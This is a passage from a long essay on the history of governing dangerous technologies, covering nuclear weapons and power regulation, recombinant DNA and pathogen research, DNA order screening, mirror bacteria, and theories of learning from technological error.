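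Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but this is almost no evidence of whether social media harms them, because only about one child in ten, on balance, lost their accounts. If each had gained as much as the adults in the 2020 deactivation experiment, average well-being across all children would have risen by less than 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to detect in a survey of about 1,000 families. The regulator plans further surveys until the end of 2027, which will be more informative if the platforms start checking ages.

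## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for a single authority. Only governments have built them, and far fewer countries have them today than American leaders once feared. But the armed forces that kept the weapons had serious accidents and often learned little from them, partly because outsiders couldn't see the records. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity, but Soviet secrecy helped cause its worst accident.

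### The plan for a world authority

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium. In early 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could have nuclear power without an arms race. They concluded that inspections would not be enough. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the consultants' proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. A United Nations agency would own all uranium mining and refining and run every plant that could help to make a bomb, while countries could still operate power stations under licence. Any secret uranium mine would be a violation, so an inspector who found one wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

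The consultants also planned to spread the agency's plants among several countries, so that none could seize a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed. Their plan included supplying "denatured" fuel that they thought nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is technically impossible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the United States was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to go on with the game.

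Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months and consider how to check compliance only once the ban was in force. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

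Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would not have given it up. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. Many American officials expected to keep their lead for years and saw little need to compromise, although two of the government's science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

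The failure suggests that rivals are unlikely to create a world authority when one of them already has the weapon and another is close to getting it. It doesn't show that such an authority would have managed the technology badly.

### An agency with conflicting jobs

Within the United States, the government did have a monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The act also stopped American scientists from sharing their work with Britain, a close ally that had helped to develop the bomb. Britain built its own anyway and tested it in 1952.

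In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors, mainly because officials feared that the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The AEC now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs were incompatible in one agency. AEC commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it was born.

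The following year the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had reservations. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt. The metal came from a part that the designers had added late as a safety measure, so the accident isn't clear evidence that the advisers were right.

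In 1957 a national laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. That year Congress limited the industry's liability for any one accident to $560 million, about 8 per cent of the estimated damage. Companies might not have built reactors without the limit, but the limit also gave them less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

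The AEC's conflict of interest did more harm in weapons testing. Between 1951 and 1962 it exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada and assured people living downwind that they were safe. Radioactive iodine fell on pastures and reached children through milk. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the iodine would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer, most of them curable. The harm was spread over many people, and the agency that caused it controlled much of the data. Scientists outside the government drew attention to fallout, partly by measuring radioactive strontium in baby teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground.

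By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A new law abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to the newly created NRC (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A separate agency took over weapons production, where it largely judged its own safety. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, and the company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

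### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Four countries had them then, and nine have them in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Kennedy had a reason to stress the worst case because he was arguing for a test ban. The gap between his warning and the outcome therefore probably overstates what controls achieved. Still, dozens of countries now have the industry and scientists to build a bomb, and only nine have one.

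They held back partly because the material is hard to make. Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that uranium ore turned out to be more common than people had thought in 1946, so controlling the mines was no longer workable. But only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope needed for bombs, and raising that share to about 90 per cent takes a large plant full of precise machines. Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that governments couldn't keep the basic science secret but could restrict materials and key components.

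Those restrictions did not fully contain the technology either. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments themselves also spread the means of making bombs. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared nuclear know-how with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Summerscales writes that France, India and Pakistan later used such help to develop weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

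Japan has no bomb, although it keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about 1,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. It relies instead on an American promise to defend it. South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons programmes when they doubted American protection, and the United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw its support. Alliances therefore seem to explain most of the restraint among the richer countries, as long as people there believe the promises. In recent polls, about three quarters of South Koreans have said they want their country to have its own bomb.

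The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear states. Its other members promise not to build a bomb and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments had created the IAEA in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority the consultants had proposed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because, by 1968, each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else getting the bomb.

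The treaty's effect is hard to measure, because countries that don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to allow for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left in 2003, and Iraq ran a secret programme while a member. Sandberg thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly, which fits this record.

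Enforcement has sometimes involved bombing. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and inspectors then lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, because leaders who fear destruction avoid war. This resembles the argument that widespread gun ownership deters criminals. Waltz's argument assumes that each new nuclear state can prevent accidental detonations and launches on false alarms. That assumption looks optimistic given the records of American forces, which had more money and experience than most.

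### Accidents in military custody

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that would have followed a deliberate drop. A safety engineer at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. He thought an electrical short during the break-up could have bypassed the switch. The public didn't see his memo until 2013.

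Another B-52 crashed near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The ordinary explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a technician at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which punctured a fuel tank. The missile blew up hours later, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

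Warning systems failed as well. On 9 November 1979 American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date.

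The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories of accidents. Some researchers believed that organisations could run dangerous systems almost without error if they put safety first, trained hard, built in backups and learned from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen in systems so complex that small faults could combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found so many close calls in the nuclear forces that he mostly agreed with Perrow. These forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, so they should have been a good example for the more optimistic theory.

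He also found that backups could create new dangers. The bomber at Thule was a backup, there to watch the base's early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar or communications had merely failed. If the plane had crashed into the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, much as they would have in a surprise attack.

Sagan's most troubling finding was that the organisations learned little from near misses. To protect their careers, officers sometimes left near misses out of reports or blamed junior staff. Senior commanders could read a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy prevented outsiders from questioning these accounts. In one near miss, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder that was probably a bear. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and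 pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Some feedback led to safety improvements. After the Thule crash the United States stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, and Sandia's engineers designed safer electrical systems in the 1970s. But the air force kept some older weapons on its alert bombers until 1990. No accident has set off a nuclear explosion. This is some evidence that the safeguards were good, but it is weaker than it looks. The near misses support letting somebody other than the owner investigate, but they don't support wider ownership, since every new owner would have accidents too.

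### Fewer warheads and no treaty

The nine states had about 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and Russia and the United States owned nearly nine tenths of them. The worldwide total in 1986 was about 70,000. From 1987 the two governments made several agreements to reduce their arsenals, with inspections of the kind Stalin had refused. The agreements were easier to reach because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race.

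The last of these agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, so no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. China never accepted such limits. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year.

### What Leningrad's operators could have told Chernobyl's

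The Soviet government designed, built, ran and inspected its own power reactors. One type, the RBMK, had two dangerous features. In most reactors the chain reaction slows when cooling water turns to steam, but in an RBMK it could speed up. The control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction, had graphite sections below them. When an operator lowered the rods from their fully raised position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the power there.

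In November 1975 operators partly lost control of an RBMK reactor near Leningrad while restarting it, and some of its fuel melted. Officials kept the accident secret, and operators at other plants didn't learn what had gone wrong. During tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, engineers found that lowering the control rods could raise the power. The designers informed the other plants and promised changes but did not make them in time.

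On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could keep the water pumps running as it slowed down. They had let the reactor's power fall far too low and withdrawn most of the control rods to restore it. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods moved back in, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The operators had broken some rules, but nobody had warned them that the shutdown system could set off a surge.

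About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. A group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Other researchers put the number for the whole of Europe at about 16,000 or more. Soviet officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town, and disclosed the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

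That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting that the operators were mainly to blame. An IAEA advisory group largely accepted this, but in 1992 it put much more weight on the reactor's design. State ownership alone doesn't explain the disaster, because a state-owned company runs all of France's power reactors and has had no comparable accident. But French engineers chose a safer type of reactor, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy.

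### Three Mile Island and the operators' own inspectors

The American nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning, though it was not a state monopoly. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor urged his colleagues to alert other plants, but the message never reached the operators who needed it. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators made the same mistake with the reactor at nearly full power. About half of the core melted, though according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission there was no major release of dangerous radiation.

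The NRC responded by emphasising training and emergency planning much more. Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. INPO grades the plants, shares the grades with the industry's chief executives and circulates reports of faults. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitors accepted this because they believed another serious accident at any one plant could close every plant. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, which encourages people to be frank but leaves the public unable to check them.

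Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period, so the fall can't all be credited to INPO. INPO also relied on the NRC's power to close a plant. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

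Both bodies could miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that revealed it.

### Whether licensing made reactors too expensive

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 24.6 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while gas kills 2.8 and nuclear power 0.03. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it assumes only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. Assuming 16,000 Chernobyl deaths instead raises it to about 0.2, still less than a hundredth of coal's.

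If strict licensing kept utilities burning coal, it caused deaths. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million air-pollution deaths by 2009, and more reactors would have prevented more. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* blames a "regulatory ratchet", in which the NRC kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. Owners of plants under construction in the 1970s and 1980s often had to change the designs midway to meet new rules, and the delays were expensive because the owners were paying high interest on loans. But utilities had begun cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis.

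Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the construction costs of American nuclear plants to find out why they rose. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. The two reactors finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, largely because builders began with an incomplete design and had trouble with prefabricated parts.

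Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, where a state-owned utility kept building similar reactors. This suggests American costs were not inevitable. But South Korean investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the savings may have come from weaker checks.

It is harder to establish whether the extra American rules made reactors safer. Serious accidents are so rare that a rule could halve the risk without visibly changing the record. The training changes after Three Mile Island addressed a known cause of the accident and probably helped. The benefit of reducing very small radiation doses is much less certain. The NRC assumes that even the smallest dose adds a proportionate risk of cancer, but researchers can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

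American politicians have largely sided with the industry. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to adopt a mission statement saying that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, much as Libby had wanted in 1955. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its assumption about small doses of radiation and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Reviews have become faster. NRC staff completed the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 they had planned. But if Eash-Gates and colleagues are right, faster approval will not reduce most of the construction costs.

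Trump also dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025, which could make the others less willing to refuse an application. Another of his orders lets the Energy Department approve some test reactors itself and sets a target of having three running by 4 July 2026. The department's job is to promote nuclear power, so for those reactors it has the conflict of interest that led Congress to abolish the AEC.

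## Genetic engineering and pathogen research

Unlike nuclear technology, which began under government control, genetic engineering began in university laboratories, and the scientists doing it asked for limits before anyone had been hurt. Their restraint worked well, but the danger turned out to be very small. Research on deadly pathogens has a worse record, and the Soviet government ran the largest known programme to turn them into weapons despite having signed a treaty against it.

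### The scientists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. The group planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and might then have put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Some of the evidence was already reassuring, since several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no apparent effect on cancer rates.

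By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to splice DNA and get bacteria to copy it. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new abilities to make toxins, and to stop splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

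About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the recombinant DNA experiments they had paused. James Watson, who had helped start the moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts and government agencies might step in, which made many scientists keener to agree on their own rules. Only four or five voted against the final statement.

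In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They said protection should be "greater at the beginning" and change as people learned more. They also recommended postponing some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. These combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. P1 meant ordinary good practice, while P4 required airlocks and showers. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Even at that survival rate, a large spill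 could leave many bacteria alive. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a ten-litre spill would release about 10 trillion, of which some 100,000 would survive.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of it. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the pause.

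The council also wanted a review board. The city manager said he had rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the danger and unbiased ones would be hard to find (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose residents instead, including a nun, a nurse, a structural engineer and a doctor who specialised in infections. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would (Cambridge Day).

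The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some local additions. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed and that the council then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. The new law banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment and set up a committee to oversee the rest. One councillor doubted that the city could stop the research, saying scientists would move it to "their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

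Cambridge now has about 130 biotechnology companies with permits for biological research. An opinion piece in the Observer argues that they came because the rules were clear. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted many of them anyway, but local regulation evidently didn't drive the industry away.

### How the rules loosened

Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revising within six months. He admits that the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection. Those experts knew that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, so they barely changed for two and a half years.

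Experiments also helped to change people's minds. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less of DNA from a tumour virus could infect mice, but feeding them microgram quantities did not. Critics thought the government's risk tests were partly public relations. According to Grist, Susan Wright charged that scientists avoided testing known pathogens for political reasons, and that some animals in the tests developed tumours anyway.

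The NIH relaxed the rules in steps. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the NIH lowered containment for many experiments with the K-12 strain in January 1980 and exempted research with the strain in July 1981. About 80 per cent of all studies used K-12. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep the remaining guidelines compulsory for institutions that received NIH money, rather than turn them into a voluntary code.

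This was also iteration, but on the rules rather than on a product already in public use. The early experiments provided feedback while the bacteria were still contained. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without documented harm to public health. That record is good evidence that the technology is safe, but only weak evidence that the guidelines were the reason, since looser rules might have worked just as well. Nobody could have known in 1975 how safe the experiments would prove, and the precautions slowed research for a few years.

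### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar chose the participants and kept the discussion to accidental harm. Berg defends this narrow scope on the grounds that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, and that three days were barely enough for the immediate risks. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) summarises Shobita Parthasarathy's criticism that the meeting reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules. According to Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025), the meeting's main legacy is this model of scientists governing themselves.

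His reply is less convincing about biological weapons. The organisers kept them off the agenda on the grounds that an international treaty already covered them. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), three of the Soviet scientists who attended were hiding their links to their country's weapons programme.

The guidelines also didn't bind private companies that took no federal money. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, probably in part because an accident would have revived the bills.

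### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran much of the work from the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people across the programme worked on diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox, and some used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

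In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1989 a defector from Biopreparat revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme to Britain, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible for the outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometres downwind of the plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

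The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Biological work would also be harder to inspect than nuclear work, because a small laboratory can grow bacteria from a single vial and destroy them quickly. The convention allows research for protective purposes, such as testing anthrax vaccines, which requires the bacteria that cause the disease. An outsider may therefore struggle to tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it feared exposing its own biodefence work and companies' secrets.

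A government can therefore enforce the rules on everyone else while its own laboratories are the main danger. Soviet officials could keep private citizens away from anthrax, but no independent body could inspect the army. Open societies have a milder version of this problem. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

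### Escapes and the American rules

Civilian laboratories have accidents as well. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Governments later reduced the official stocks of the virus to two sites, one of which is now Vector, a Siberian institute that had worked on smallpox as a weapon. The SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, infected nine people and killed one. A flu strain that had vanished in 1957 returned in 1977 almost unchanged, so it had probably come out of a freezer, perhaps for a vaccine trial. Investigators still don't know whether Covid-19 began with infected animals or a laboratory accident, and China has not released all the data they want.

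The hardest cases are experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, revealed that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could show which natural strains to watch for. Critics thought it created the threat it was meant to prevent. Flu researchers paused these experiments for about a year, as the DNA scientists had paused theirs, but resumed them without settling the argument.

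In 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review, which examined only a handful of projects. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement policy was in place. He gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they missed the deadline.

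These rules mostly have the same gap as the 1976 guidelines, because they work by withholding federal money. Separate laws require anyone, including private companies, who possesses listed pathogens to register, but a list works poorly against newly created pathogens.

### Screening DNA orders

Scientists can now order DNA from a company by submitting its genetic sequence. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought by mail for about $100,000. Many sellers compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Several large companies founded a consortium for this screening in 2009.

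US law doesn't require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. A company that screens has to pay for it and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while the benefit goes to the public. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 sellers, and 36 of them sent the DNA. No law forbade the sales, and building a virus from the pieces would still have taken considerable skill.

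A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the policy within 90 days, and they missed that deadline too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory, which would at least stop careful sellers from losing business to careless ones within Europe. Sellers also need to keep updating their screening software. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI could redesign toxin genes to evade such software, and they helped develop a patch.

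### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA has a right-handed twist. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science*.

They worry that immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria might fail to detect or attack a mirror bacterium, because both recognise molecules partly by shape. The bacterium could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. It might have trouble finding food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and engineers could give the bacterium a way to use ordinary sugars.

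Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project. The group estimated that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and asked funders not to support attempts to make one. Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the group wants research on them to continue. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, would help drug makers but also bring a mirror cell much closer.

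### Why the makers held back

The 1974 moratorium needed only a few hundred researchers to cooperate, and most of them knew one another and depended on the same funders. They published their work, so colleagues would probably have noticed if someone broke the moratorium. According to the National Library of Medicine, they were also already used to guidance from NIH committees. They wanted to keep politicians from writing the rules, so their restraint was partly self-interested.

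Waiting cost them little money, because nobody yet had a product to sell. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial hopes that were already growing. South Seattle Emerald reports that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the splicing method, which later brought in about $255 million. An organiser of Asilomar knew about the application and kept quiet, fearing that the participants would seem to want rules only so they could get back to work. A permanent ban, unlike a short pause, would have made the patent worthless. Berg doubts that the same approach would work today on questions where money and moral disagreement play a larger part.

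Mirror bacteria meet the same conditions for now. Few laboratories could try to make one, and no company depends on them. As the tools become cheaper, more people will be able to try, and some may ignore the consensus. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most experts thought it was far too early. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Punishment would be of little use against a bacterium that had already spread, so governments that want to prevent this would need to turn the scientists' request into law while the work is still difficult.

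## When iteration has made technologies safer

Aircraft makers learned a great deal from accidents, but makers of leaded petrol learned almost nothing from the harm it did. Around 1980, largely because of nuclear power and pollution, social scientists began to look for general rules about when people can learn from a technology's failures. Their theories suggest six conditions for such learning, which fit most but not all of the historical cases.

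### Four theories about error

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In his example, the car's design was easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or lead in petrol.

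Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of a decision that is easy to correct as one where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake "imposes only small costs" that they can soon eliminate. A glider flown low over sand meets this test, but a large reactor that takes ten years to build does not.

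Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't know how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out what it would cost to monitor the air for exhaust. He suggests a weaker rule, that some of the designs people develop should be easy to correct.

The dilemma has also proved less severe than Collingridge feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews about forty years of cases, finds that governments often managed new technologies well when the type of harm was familiar. For example, chemists already know a lot about a new engine's exhaust gases, even though the engine may surprise its designers. The worst delays came when scientists first had to discover how the harm happened, as with smog and damage to the ozone layer.

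The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), defended trial and error against "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will create. He argued that people can't list every danger in advance, and that they discover dangers by taking small risks and get better at recovering from surprises. According to Contemporary Thinkers, an online guide to political writers, he also warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use could lead people to replace it with one they knew much less about.

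Wildavsky allowed an exception for large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that people must anticipate trouble when "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". But in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident at Three Mile Island had refuted him. He wrote that accidents suggest that risk is part of life. That is true, but a regulator can't use it to decide which technologies belong under the exception.

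His argument is also weaker when some people make the mistakes and others suffer from them. Stirling (2016), who defends precaution, thinks criticism of it comes more from the power of interests around regulators than from any flaw in precaution.

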